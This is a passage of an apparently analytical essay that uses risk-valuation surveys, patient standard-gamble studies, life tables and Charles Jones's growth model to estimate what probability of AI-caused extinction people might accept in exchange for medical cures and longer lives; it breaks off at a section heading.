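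Chilton and colleagues argued that the choice of rule does not affect the estimate of dread. If a person uses the same rule with the causes hidden and with them named, the rule's effect cancels out when one rate is divided by the other. In follow-up interviews, 12 of 13 participants described using a rule consistently. But the estimates differed between people who used different rules. The average dread effect for car accidents relative to pedestrian accidents was 1.0 among people who evened up the totals, 2.4 among those who compared the increases and 11.2 among those who compared percentages. The last two groups were very small, and removing four extreme answers cut the 11.2 to 4.8.

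This effect doesn't cancel out in a survey that asks only one set of questions. Suppose a respondent reads that she has a 20% chance of dying of cancer and a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. If she tries to make the two risks equal, she will accept added extinction risk until it nears 20%, however bad she thinks extinction would be.

### Refusing to trade

Some respondents will not accept more of one risk, however much the other falls. Between 21% and 30% of people in the first three pairs of the telephone survey preferred to control pollution even when the health programme would save 100 times as many lives. Subramanian and Cropper called such preferences lexicographic, meaning that a person puts one consideration first and no amount of anything else can outweigh it. The median respondent's ratio of about one or two does not reflect these people's preferences.

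Perhaps they didn't believe that smoking education could save 100 times as many lives as pollution control. Subramanian and Cropper doubted this because people's comments suggested they had accepted the assumptions, and because disbelief would not explain why refusals were more common for some programmes than others. The second argument is weak, because a hundredfold advantage may be easier to believe for some programmes. Either way, someone who refuses to accept any risk of extinction could be expressing a moral conviction or rejecting the question, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

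### One extreme answer in five

Refusals and near-refusals have a large effect on averages. Suppose five people rate how many times worse death from cause B is than death from cause A, and they answer 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 1,000. The median is 2, but the mean is 201.5, almost all of it due to the fifth answer. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the answers' product, is about 5.3.

If the fifth person had said a million, the mean would be about 200,000 and the geometric mean about 21, but the median would still be 2. If she had refused to trade at all, her ratio would be infinite and so would both means. Researchers can record the questionnaire's highest figure for her, but that figure may then largely determine the mean, as it did in the bronchitis study.

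The mean also depends on the direction of the ratio. If the same five people say how bad A is relative to B, their answers become 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.001, with a mean of 0.75. That makes B about 1.3 times as bad as A, rather than 200 times. The median and the geometric mean give consistent results in both directions.

Chilton and colleagues had about 140 answers comparing rail deaths with pedestrian deaths. The mean dread effect was 14,532, but it fell to 185 when they removed the four highest and four lowest answers. The geometric mean of all the answers was 8.6 and the median was 3.1. They preferred the geometric mean, partly because they thought a few people should not have so much influence on safety policy. But the arithmetic mean takes into account how strongly a minority feels, whereas the median shows the value that would divide the public in half. In a survey about extinction,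 that minority may include the people who have thought hardest about it.

### A game played for real money

In 2013 economists at Newcastle University tried to reduce these problems in an experiment with 180 undergraduates. Each student imagined choosing between two jobs in different parts of a city. One area had an extra risk of 5 in 100,000 per decade of one kind of road injury, and the other had the same extra risk of a different kind, which could be fatal. The students then worked down a table in which their preferred area became steadily more dangerous, and marked the row where they would switch to the other area.

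Some students stayed at the starting point, treating two very different injuries as equally bad. Others reached the end of the table without switching. In the comparison of a serious injury with death, this meant accepting an extra 14,313 in 100,000 chance of the injury (about one in seven) to avoid an extra 5 in 100,000 chance of death.

Before the survey, about half of the students played a game with ten tokens worth £1 each. They chose between wheels of 100,000 coloured segments, a few of which would cost them some or all of their tokens. The economists then spun the wheels, so a careless choice could cost real money. They also varied the survey's wording, telling some students only the increase in each risk and others the new total.

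The game significantly reduced the number of students who stayed at the starting point, but not the number who never switched. It also made the answers less scattered and raised the average ratios. Stating total risks reduced the number who never switched, but not the number who stayed at the starting point.

Three-quarters of these students were studying economics, and the general public might learn more or less from the wheels than they did. Less scattered answers are also not necessarily more accurate. Students who had practised trading tokens may have given less scattered answers about injuries because they chose more carefully, or because they had learned that the researchers expected them to trade.

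### From a few in a million to a few in a hundred

All of these rates come from small risks or modest public programmes. The British participants considered risk increases of 10 or 30 in 50 million. A 1% chance of extinction is 50,000 times larger than the smaller increase. The telephone survey and Viscusi's survey asked about numbers of lives saved, so respondents could answer without considering their own risk of death.

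Applying such a rate to larger risks can go wrong, as the rail figure shows. If dying in a rail crash were 8.65 times as bad as dying as a pedestrian, a person would rather be certain of being killed by a car than face a 12% chance of dying on a train. Hardly anyone would make that choice. The figure therefore cannot measure how much worse the death itself is, though it may describe how people react to tiny risks of rail accidents.

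Applying one of these rates to extinction would require a further leap, because in all of these studies other people survive.

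## What risk of death patients accept for a cure

Medical researchers ask patients what chance of dying they would accept in return for a cure, and the typical answer is often 10% or more. The risks they ask about are far larger than the few in a million in the road-safety studies. Of the survey questions that have been tested, this is the closest to asking what risk of extinction people would accept for the cures that AI might bring.

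### The standard gamble

In a standard gamble, a patient imagines a treatment that will either cure her or kill her. If she declines it, she goes on living with her disease. An interviewer might first ask whether she would take the treatment at a 1% chance of death. If she says yes, the interviewer raises the probability and asks again until she finds the two options equally good. The probability at that indifference point is her maximum acceptable risk, the highest probability of a harm that she will accept for a stated benefit.

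Her answer also gives a value for life with the disease, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. If p is the probability of death at which she is indifferent, the two options have the same expected value:

value of life with the disease = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

Suppose a woman with arthritis would take the treatment at a 5% chance of death, would refuse it at 15% and cannot decide at 10%. Life with arthritis is then worth 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 to her. By the same arithmetic, the median accepted risk of 0.32 in Greensboro gives life with bronchitis a value of 0.68.

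The formula assumes that the cure restores full health. A patient with other illnesses would recover only to some lower value, and her maximum acceptable risk is then:

p = 1 − (value of life with the disease ÷ value of life after the cure)

If those values are 0.72 and 0.9, she should accept up to a 20% chance of death for a cure that would raise the value of her life by 0.18. The acceptable risk is slightly larger than the gain because it equals the gain divided by the value of her life after the cure, which is less than 1.

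The formula also assumes that the patient has no special dislike of gambling with her life. If both options were risky, that dislike might apply to each and cancel out, but it cannot here because one option is certain. A patient who hates her disease but hates gambling more may refuse even a 2% risk of death, and her disease would then be scored as mild.

### Arthritis

In *Willingness to pay and accept risks to cure chronic disease*, Thompson (1986) reported interviews with 247 people who had rheumatoid arthritis. Trained interviewers asked how large a risk of death they would take for a cure and how much of their income they would pay for one. On average, the patients said they would accept a 27% chance of immediate death or pay 22% of household income. The 27% risk implies a value of 0.73 for life with arthritis, on a scale where death is 0 and life without arthritis is 1.

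Nearly everyone (98%) could name a maximum risk they would accept, while 84% gave plausible answers about money. This somewhat supports the claim that people find risks easier to trade than dollars, though giving a plausible answer may be a stricter test than giving any answer at all. Of the aspects of the disease, pain was most strongly associated with the risk people would take, and difficulty with everyday activities was most strongly associated with the amount they would pay.

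*Willingness to accept risk in the treatment of rheumatic disease* (O'Brien, Elswood and Calin) used the standard gamble with 100 patients at a hospital in Bath, England. Half had rheumatoid arthritis and half had ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis that mainly affects the spine. The patients considered a new drug that might kill them and named the highest risk of death they would accept for each of four benefits. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the average answers, using 1 − 0.207, or 0.793, as the value of life with the disease.

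| Benefit of the drug | Average maximum acceptable risk of death | Implied value of life with that benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Total cure | 20.7% | 1 |
| Relief of pain | 16.9% | 0.95 |
| Return to normal functioning | 14.5% | 0.93 |
| Relief of stiffness | 13.1% | 0.91 |

Patients would risk less for partial relief than for a cure, as they should. But the three partial benefits together add about 0.42 to the value of life, twice as much as a cure, which would include all three. The benefits partly overlap, because a patient without pain can also move more easily. Patients may also have named a fairly large risk for any worthwhile improvement without thinking hard about the size of the improvement, as respondents seem to have done in the telephone survey.

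Patients who had been ill for longer accepted less risk. They may have adapted to the disease. If so, the risk a patient accepts would depend partly on when in their illness they were asked.

### HIV

People whose HIV responds to treatment can expect to live almost as long as anyone else, so they have much more to lose if a cure kills them than someone who is already dying. *What risk of death would people take to be cured of HIV* (Murray, Kratka and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 200 people with stable HIV at clinics associated with two Boston hospitals. The typical respondent had been diagnosed 19 years earlier. The survey described an existing cure that killed some patients, rather than an experimental one, so that a wish to help others by taking part in research would not influence the answers.

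The first question offered a 1% chance of death and a 99% chance of a cure, and 73% said they would definitely or probably take it. The second offered a 99% chance of death and a 1% chance of a cure, and 26% said yes. Each question came with a picture of 100 cartoon figures showing how many would survive. Respondents then named the largest chance of death they would accept.

The median risk of death that patients would accept for a cure was 10%. Eighteen per cent would accept no risk, and aidsmap's *I'm prepared to die to be cured of HIV* notes that a quarter would accept no more than 1%. Another quarter would accept 50% or more.

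Some of the highest answers are hard to believe. Although 26% of respondents said yes to a 99% chance of death, only 10% later gave 90% or more as the maximum risk they would accept. The 21 people who skipped the last question are too few to explain the gap, so some respondents must have contradicted themselves. Murray and colleagues counted 24 of the 179 respondents as inconsistent, but they included only people who contradicted a "definitely" answer.

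In *HIV Cure Research*, Kratka, Ubel and colleagues (2019) asked 22 people the same questions in interviews. More than a quarter of them would accept a 99% or 100% risk of death, according to *Willingness to risk death endpoint in HIV cure-related research* (Dubé and Dee, 2020). A 100% risk of death leaves no chance of a cure, so accepting it makes no sense for someone who wants one. Dubé and Dee suspected that the questions had confused people. Some may instead have been expressing how badly they wanted to be rid of the virus.

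### Does the risk match the benefit?

Murray and colleagues also asked people to rate how healthy they expected to be in five years, from 0 for death to 100 for the best health possible at their age. The average rating was 77.7 if they stayed on their medicines and 89.1 if they were cured. Using these averages as the values in the formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of 1 − (0.777 ÷ 0.891), or about 13%, close to the median answer of 10%.

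This agreement may be a coincidence, because people who expected a cure to improve their health more did not accept significantly more risk. The researchers thought this might be because people had difficulty with the risk questions. If so, the 10% is a weaker measure of how people value a cure than it seems.

Having a job was a better predictor. After adjusting for other characteristics, Murray and colleagues found that employed people named a maximum risk 15 percentage points higher than people without work. People with better finances also tended to name a higher maximum. Dubé and Dee found this odd, since people with stable lives have more to lose. The formula is consistent with either result, because people with better lives lose more by dying but may also gain more from a cure.

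Respondents also accepted more risk if they thought their present treatment was more likely to cause serious side effects over the next 20 years. The median respondent put the chance that the medicines would stop working in that time at 30%. Murray and colleagues considered such fears exaggerated, citing a study of early combination treatments that found a failure rate below 10% after ten years. People who are too pessimistic about life without the cure will accept too much risk to get it. Respondents to a survey about AI could do the same if they underestimate how much medicine would improve without AI.

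### Choosing between treatments

Instead of asking directly for a maximum, a choice experiment shows patients pairs of treatments that differ in several ways, including how well they work and how dangerous they are. From many such choices, a statistical model estimates how much each feature adds to a treatment's appeal or takes away from it. The maximum acceptable risk is the amount of extra risk that exactly cancels the benefit:

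maximum acceptable risk = appeal gained from the benefit ÷ appeal lost per unit of risk

Suppose relief from severe symptoms adds 30 points to a treatment's appeal, and each extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly risk subtracts 4 points. The maximum acceptable risk is then (30 ÷ 4) × 0.1% = 0.75% a year.

*Crohn's disease patients' risk-benefit preferences* applies this method to Crohn's, a painful inflammatory bowel disease. To go from severe daily symptoms to remission, patients would accept a 0.69% to 0.81% yearly risk of a life-threatening complication, depending on which of three complications it was. To go from moderate symptoms to remission, they would accept 0.39% to 0.55%. *Multiple sclerosis patients' benefit-risk preferences* found that its 651 patients would accept a 0.38% yearly risk of death or disability from a brain infection if a drug cut their relapses from four to one and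 delayed the disease's progression by five years instead of three.

These patients seem far more cautious than those who accepted a 20% or 27% risk of death for a cure, but their risks recur every year. A yearly risk of 0.69% to 0.81% adds up to 7–8% over ten years and 24–28% over forty. Much of the apparent difference may therefore come from spreading the risk over time. A recurring risk is still easier to accept than a single risk of the same total size, because most of the people it harms have some good years first, and a patient can stop taking the drug.

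The form of the question probably matters too. Patients in a choice experiment see only the risks the researchers describe, whereas the Boston patients could name any figure from 0 to 100. *Differences in HIV cure clinical trial preferences* describes a choice experiment with 195 French patients whose HIV was under control and 160 physicians. The risk of severe side effects influenced choices more than the other four trial features that were varied, so these patients seem unlikely to accept a 99% chance of death.

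### People who are not yet ill

Most people who answer a question about AI will not have the diseases it might cure. They are more like the 289 respondents in *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, who were parents, siblings or children of people with the disease. The respondents imagined having a 60% chance of developing it within two years, which a preventive treatment would cut to 20%. The survey then used a threshold technique, which kept the benefit fixed and raised or lowered one risk until the respondent changed their choice.

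On average, the relatives would accept a 29% risk of mild side effects and a 9% risk of serious infection, but only a 0.85% risk of a serious side effect. The treatment reduced the risk of arthritis by 40 percentage points. At the same rate, they would accept about a 2% risk of a serious side effect to avoid certain arthritis (0.85 ÷ 0.4). Thompson's patients would accept a 27% risk of death to be cured of the same disease, although death is presumably at least as bad as a serious side effect.

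Perhaps people who live with arthritis know how bad it is and the relatives underestimate it. But the two groups also answered different questions, decades apart. The relatives may have found a treatment's side effects more disturbing than an illness that might never come. Whatever the explanation, figures from patients could greatly overstate the risk healthy people would accept for the same cures.

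CHIBE's *Study explores willingness to trade off years of life*, an interview about research at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that people's current quality of life also influenced how they traded years of life for an HIV cure. The researchers wondered whether people would still take such risks if their lives improved first.

### From a patient's own death to everyone's

The comparison with AI does hold in one important respect, because a patient in a standard gamble also risks death for a better or longer life rather than for money. The formula for her maximum acceptable risk would apply equally well to someone comparing life now with life after AI has cured the major diseases.

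But patients normally choose only for themselves, and people may choose differently for others. *Patients', Parents', and Physicians' Risk-Benefit Trade-Off Preferences for Crohn's Disease Treatments* (2007) reports that parents would accept more risk than adult patients to treat severe symptoms, but less to treat moderate ones. So people are not always more careful with other people's lives. The parents may have felt that doing nothing about a child's severe illness was also dangerous.

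*Gene therapy as a potential therapeutic option for Duchenne muscular dystrophy* draws on interviews with 17 parents of children with Duchenne, a fatal muscle disease. Seven found a 1% risk from the treatment very worrying or unacceptable. Some thought their child was more likely than others to be the one in a hundred, because they had already had the rare misfortune of having a child with Duchenne. Several wanted to wait until their child was old enough to share in the decision. An AI catastrophe would also cause future generations to lose their lives, and they could never share in the decision.

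Patients can also refuse a risky treatment. *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment* compares patients on natalizumab, a drug that can cause a dangerous brain infection, with patients on other drugs. Both groups rated the acceptability of various treatment risks from 0 to 10. For a 1 in 100 risk, the average rating was 4.3 among natalizumab patients and 2.4 among the others. Patients who accept more risk may have been more likely to choose natalizumab, or taking it may have made them more willing to accept risk. Either way, both groups could have a treatment that suited them. Similarly, the 18% in the Boston survey who would take no risk could keep taking their pills while others tried the cure, but an AI catastrophe would kill them even if they had refused the risk.

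Patients may not be allowed to take a risk they are willing to accept. Dubé and Dee note that the US Food and Drug Administration treats people with well-controlled HIV as "otherwise healthy volunteers", who should face only extremely low risks in research. They also cite the bioethicist David Resnik, who would not allow a study with a 1 in 100 chance of serious harm. By that standard, most of the Boston patients accepted too high a risk of death. Bostrom's surgery comparison avoids part of this objection, because his patient would otherwise die.

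The last difference is that a patient who dies leaves other people behind. Dubé and Dee mention Jesse Gelsinger, whose death in a gene therapy trial in 1999 led to closer review of the rules for such research. After an extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Dubé and Dee also describe the Last Gift study, in which people with six months or less to live donate their bodies to HIV research that they know will not cure them. These volunteers care about what happens after they die. Someone who shares that concern could reasonably accept a 10% risk of her own death for a cure and still refuse a much smaller risk of human extinction.

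## Putting cures and extinction in the same unit

A cure for cancer would lower a person's chance of dying in every later year of her life, whereas a decision to build dangerous AI could expose her to a single large risk. To compare the two, she needs a common unit, either deaths or years of life, and the choice greatly affects the answer.

### Counting deaths

IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock*, which uses United Nations projections, gives about 63.1 million deaths a year. Scoop reported a UN estimate of nearly 8.2 billion people in mid-2024, so about 0.77% of people die each year. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* gives almost the same rate for 2024, 7.64 deaths per 1,000 people, or 0.76%.

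A 1% chance of extinction would cause 82 million deaths on average, about as many as now occur in 16 months. Suppose AI's cures prevented a quarter of all deaths, or some 16 million a year. They would take just over five years to prevent as many deaths as the 1% risk would cause on average. As a rule:

break-even extinction probability = fall in the yearly death rate × number of years counted

A quarter of 0.76% is 0.19%, so counting 5 years gives a break-even probability of about 1%, and counting 40 years gives 7.6%.

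But it isn't clear over how many years to count deaths. A cure only postpones death, because someone saved from cancer at 70 will die of something else later. Over 120 years, cures would prevent almost no deaths among people now alive, and extinction would add almost none, because nearly all of those people would have died by then anyway. Extinction and cures both change when people die, and a count of deaths leaves that out.

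### Counting years of life

Let L₀ be the average number of years people have left without the cures, and L₁ the average with them. Suppose that developing the AI carries a one-off probability p of killing everyone at once, and otherwise delivers the cures. People then have (1 − p) × L₁ years left on average. Setting this equal to L₀ gives the break-even extinction probability:

p = 1 − L₀ ÷ L₁

This is the formula for a patient's maximum acceptable risk in a standard gamble, with years of life replacing the value of each health state.

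Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73. His estimate of L₀ is probably slightly too low, because people who have reached 30 have survived childhood and can expect to live past 73.

If the cures add three years, the break-even probability is 1 − 40/43, or about 7%. Out of 100 such gambles, people would gain three years each in 93 (279 in all) and lose 40 years each in 7 (280 in all). The break-even probability is 33% if the cures add 20 years, and 50% if they double the remaining 40 years to 80. Another 40 years raises it only to 67%. It stays below 100% however long the cures make life. Bostrom gets 97% by assuming that people would live for another 1,400 years.

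### What the end of cancer or heart disease would add

Demographers can check the estimate that curing cancer would add three years to life expectancy by using a cause-elimination life table, which recalculates life expectancy as if nobody died of a certain disease. The estimate may seem low because the people cancer would have killed stay in the table and die later of other causes.

In the 2025 tables from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, eliminating cancer adds 3.07 years to life expectancy at birth for men and 2.66 for women. Eliminating heart disease adds 1.36 and 1.08 years, respectively. Eliminating cancer, heart disease and stroke together adds 5.84 and 4.77 years, more than the sum of the three separate gains, because someone saved from cancer can no longer die of a heart attack instead.

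American figures are similar, though heart disease matters more. *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001*, an official report, found a gain of almost four years from eliminating heart disease and more than three from eliminating cancer. So three added years is about right for a complete cancer cure in a rich country. Five added years, closer to the Japanese gain from eliminating all three diseases, would raise the break-even probability from 7% to 11% for someone with 40 years left.

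These gains are small because most people who die of these diseases are old. About 25% of Japanese men die of cancer, so an average gain of 3.07 years across all men means about 12 years for each man saved. The same calculation gives 14 years for women. Each person killed in an extinction would lose about 40 years on average. Counting deaths gives a cancer death and an extinction death equal weight, although the person killed in an extinction loses roughly three times as many years.

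The tables also show the danger of a common shortcut. Bostrom writes his rule in terms of mortality rates. If a person's mortality rate stays the same throughout her life, her expected remaining years are one divided by that rate, and the break-even probability becomes:

p = 1 − (mortality rate with the cures ÷ mortality rate without them)

This shortcut works for his scenario, in which rejuvenation keeps everyone's mortality rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. It fails badly for ordinary cures. Cancer, heart disease and stroke kill 45% of Japanese men, so the shortcut would give a break-even probability of about 45% for eliminating them, while the life table gives 6.7% for a newborn boy. The shortcut's figure is too high because a man saved from cancer at 80 soon faces a high risk of dying from something else.

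### How much longer AI might make lives

Doubling people's remaining years would require slowing ageing as well as curing the major diseases. Some people in the AI industry expect AI to slow ageing. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, set out the best-known version of this forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He guesses that it would speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

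Amodei expects this to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's, and cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more. He also suggests human lifespan could double to 150 years. A 30-year-old who lived that long would have 120 years left, three times Bostrom's 40, which gives a break-even probability of 67%.

He defends the doubling by noting that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. That comparison is weak, as he partly admits, because much of the earlier gain came from saving children, which cannot be repeated where few children now die. He also cites some drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and some turtles that live for 200 years. These facts suggest that longer lives are possible, but not that humans could achieve them within a decade.

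The main objection is that experiments and trials slow medicine down more than a shortage of ideas does. Amodei says that many biologists doubt AI's value because they think it can analyse data but not produce more or better data. He replies that powerful AI would do the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments and running them through laboratory robots or human assistants. He also argues that a few discoveries, such as gene editing, drive most progress, and that scientists could often have made them years earlier.

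He still accepts much of the objection. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, experiments on people often take years, and studies of long-term outcomes can take decades, so he is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. But he thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he expects other highly effective treatments to move almost as fast.

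The vaccine is a favourable example because, during a pandemic, researchers can soon see whether vaccinated people catch the disease less often. A drug against ageing has to work over decades, and Amodei acknowledges that researchers would need reliable early measures of ageing to test one quickly. Until someone has shown that such a measure predicts how long people live, a good result on it would provide little evidence about L₁.

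PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* describes a panel at Davos in January 2025 where Amodei again named the physical world and human bureaucracy as the main obstacles. Any drugs AI proposes, he said, still have to go through trials and win approval. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said on the same panel that AI was cutting drug discovery from years to months, a claim that doesn't measure how much longer patients live.

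Only results in patients can show that. A trial that began after Amodei's essay appeared could have shown by 2026 that a new drug slows a disease over a year or two, but not that it lets people live to 150. Clinical evidence from 2025 and 2026 can therefore support the claim that a particular disease can be cured, which would add a few years of life at most according to the Japanese figures, but the doubling of lifespan is still a forecast.

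### If the cures would come anyway

Medicine is improving even without powerful AI, but the comparison so far has been between having the cures and never having them. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and says that at this pace human scientists would eliminate most cancer this century. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by nearly 80% in 75 years, but the 95% cut he expects from AI would take almost 150 years.

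Suppose that safer methods would deliver the same cures ten years later than AI would. Most people now alive would still benefit. The only ones to lose by waiting would be those who died during the ten years. At a death rate of 0.76% a year, their share of the population is:

1 − (1 − 0.0076)¹⁰ = 7.3%

If the people who die while waiting would have gained as much from the cures as everyone else, waiting costs 0.073 × (L₁ − L₀) years per person. Going ahead now costs p × L₁ years. The two are equal when:

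p = 0.073 × (1 − L₀ ÷ L₁)

Waiting ten years therefore cuts every break-even probability to about a fourteenth. The probability falls from 7% to 0.5% if the cures add three years of life, and from 50% to 3.7% if they double remaining life. Even if the cures let people live for 1,400 years, it is only 7.1%.

The 7.3% is approximate. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) notes that the crude death rate is not adjusted for age structure. People now alive will be ten years older by the end of the wait, which raises their death rate, while some deaths in the world total will be of babies not yet born. These errors are modest over ten years but would be serious over fifty, by which time most of today's middle-aged people would have died.

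Using one constant mortality rate for both parts of the calculation would be a worse mistake. If people have 40 years left on average, the constant rate has to be 2.5% a year. At that rate, 22% of them would die within ten years, three times the actual share. The world's death rate is much lower than 2.5% because so many people are young, but their death rate will rise as they age.

The calculation also assumes that the later cures will certainly come and carry no extinction risk of their own. If they do carry some risk, the relevant figure is roughly the extra risk of going ahead now. If there is an even chance that the later cures never come, the break-even probability for a doubling of remaining life rises from 3.7% to about 27%. A respondent's answer may therefore depend more on whether she believes the cures would ever come without powerful AI than on how long she thinks the wait would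 be.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Other assumptions matter too. The table starts with someone who has 40 years left and would otherwise never get the cures, then changes one assumption in each row.

| Change | Break-even probability if the cures add 3 years | If they add 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 50% |
| She has 20 years left, not 40 | 13% | 67% |
| She discounts later years by 3% a year | 3.6% | 23% |
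| The added years are half as good as her other years | 3.6% | 33% |
| The cures have a one-in-four chance of working | 1.8% | 20% |
| The same cures would come anyway in ten years | 0.5% | 3.7% |

Older people have fewer years to lose, so a given gain in life expectancy justifies a larger extinction risk for them. They gain fewer years from ordinary cures, which lowers the justified risk, but the first effect is stronger. The next table combines the Japanese ministry's figures for remaining life expectancy in 2025 with its figures for the years gained by eliminating cancer, heart disease and stroke together.

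| Age | Years left (men / women) | Years gained (men / women) | Break-even probability (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 81.35 / 87.33 | 5.84 / 4.77 | 6.7% / 5.2% |
| 65 | 19.68 / 24.52 | 4.77 / 3.77 | 19.5% / 13.3% |
| 75 | 12.24 / 15.88 | 3.60 / 3.02 | 22.7% / 16.0% |
| 90 | 4.38 / 5.66 | 1.47 / 1.42 | 25.1% / 20.1% |

A 75-year-old man would break even at more than three times the risk at which a newborn boy would. But a catastrophe would kill both, so no single probability is the break-even point for everyone.

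Some people discount future years of life, valuing a year less the further away it is. Cures that only prolong life add years at the end, where discounting reduces their value most, while an early catastrophe would also take nearer years, which are discounted less. At a discount rate r, L years of life that are certain to be lived are worth (1 − e^(−rL)) ÷ r years at today's value. At 3%, 40 years are worth 23.3, 43 are worth 24.2 and 80 are worth 30.3.

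The 3% discount rate should reflect impatience alone. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) builds on an older economic model in which the chance of dying is enough to make people discount the future, since they may not live to see it. Life expectancy already accounts for that chance, so including it in the discount rate would count it twice.

**Health.** If the cures kept people alive but frail, the extra years would be worth less, as the table shows. Cures could also improve years that people would have lived anyway. Suppose a woman has 40 years left, and the last 8 would be in poor health, each worth three-quarters of a healthy year. Her 40 years are worth 38 healthy ones. If the cures gave her 43 healthy years instead, the break-even probability would be 1 − 38/43, or about 12%, compared with 7% when health makes no difference.

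**Failure.** Let c be the probability that the cures work if there is no catastrophe. The expected gain is then c × (L₁ − L₀), and the formula becomes:

p = 1 − L₀ ÷ [L₀ + c × (L₁ − L₀)]

This assumes that the AI is equally dangerous whether or not it can produce the cures. If Jones is right that the same abilities could produce both the cures and the catastrophe, an AI too weak to cure cancer may also be too weak to kill everyone. In that case, the possibility that AI fails to produce the cures would not lower the break-even risk for an AI strong enough to do both.

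### Why a person may accept more or less than the break-even risk

At the break-even probability of 7%, a person can expect the same number of years with the AI as without it, but she may have good reasons to prefer one or the other.

She may refuse a much smaller risk because she values her next 40 years more than any that might follow, dislikes gambling with her life, or cares about people who will never be born if humanity dies out. The formula gives no weight to these reasons. But Jones's model does allow for the possibility that extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, which greatly changes the recommended level of risk. A mother whose child has a fatal disease, however, could reasonably accept a risk much higher than 7%, even if her own life expectancy would fall.

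The risk people say they would accept can differ greatly from the risk that a count of life-years implies. A cure would have added few years to the lives of the Boston HIV patients, so their break-even risk of death was close to zero. But the median risk they said they would accept was 10%, perhaps because they also expected a cure to improve their health.

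## Charles Jones's model: why longer lives raise the acceptable risk

A count of life-years leaves out money, but AI might make people much richer as well as longer-lived. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), Jones combined income, length of life and extinction in one calculation. He imagined a benevolent planner who decides for everyone whether to use a powerful AI. He made assumptions about how much people value consumption and years of life, then computed the highest risk of extinction the planner should take. He didn't ask anyone what risk they would accept.

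### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's simpler model, the AI makes consumption grow at a rate g while it runs, but each year it has a chance δ of killing everyone. The planner chooses how many years, T, to run it. Consumption per person rises by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that consumption then stays level forever.

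The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Jones takes a value of $10 million per statistical life for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which makes each year worth $250,000. This is about six times average US consumption of $40,000 per person. Let v stand for this ratio. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by a fraction g, but the expected loss of life is worth δ × v. The planner should stop when the two are equal:

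v = g ÷ δ

Suppose the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk. The planner should run it until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six. The ratio rises as people get richer, and how fast it rises depends on their utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption, with today's US average set at 1. The number γ measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses value. The constant ū is chosen so that v equals 6 today, and death has a utility of zero. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility.

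With this logarithmic utility, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g ÷ δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on for any of these values of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the useful result is how sharply the answer changes between them.

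The answer also differs between rich and poor. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, so someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times her own yearly consumption. At a yearly risk of 2%, she would gain from running the AI for about five years, while the average American would refuse to start. They cannot both get what they prefer, because extinction would kill them both.

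Jones assumes that growth stops when the AI is switched off. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk" (2024), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows for 2% growth without AI. In the case where this mattered most, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15. In another case, the planner would no longer use the AI at all.

### Why extra consumption soon adds little

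When γ is 2, ū has to be 7, and the utility function becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. An average American today has a utility of 6. Doubling her consumption raises it to 6.5 and a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, but no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Economists call this bounded utility.

Jones's richer model shows what the ceiling means for extinction risk. The planner now decides once whether to adopt the AI, which brings a single chance of killing everyone at the start, not a yearly one. Welfare is the discounted sum of the utility of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born. Jones calls the break-even extinction probability a cutoff:

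cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and the mortality rate is 1%, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. Let r be the planner's discount rate minus the birth rate, which Jones sets at 1%, and let m be the mortality rate. When γ is 2, welfare per person now alive is:

W = 7 ÷ (r + m) − 1 ÷ (r + m + g)

Without AI, this is 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ 0.04, or 325. If AI raises growth to 10% but doesn't change mortality, the value is 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ 0.12, or about 342. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%.

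Faster growth than that hardly raises the cutoff. Some economists discuss a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite in a finite time. If this happened immediately, welfare would be 350 and the cutoff 7.1%. A jump from 6 to the ceiling of 7 would by itself justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%, but ordinary growth would take people part of the way there anyway, which halves the figure.

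### Why longer lives keep adding value

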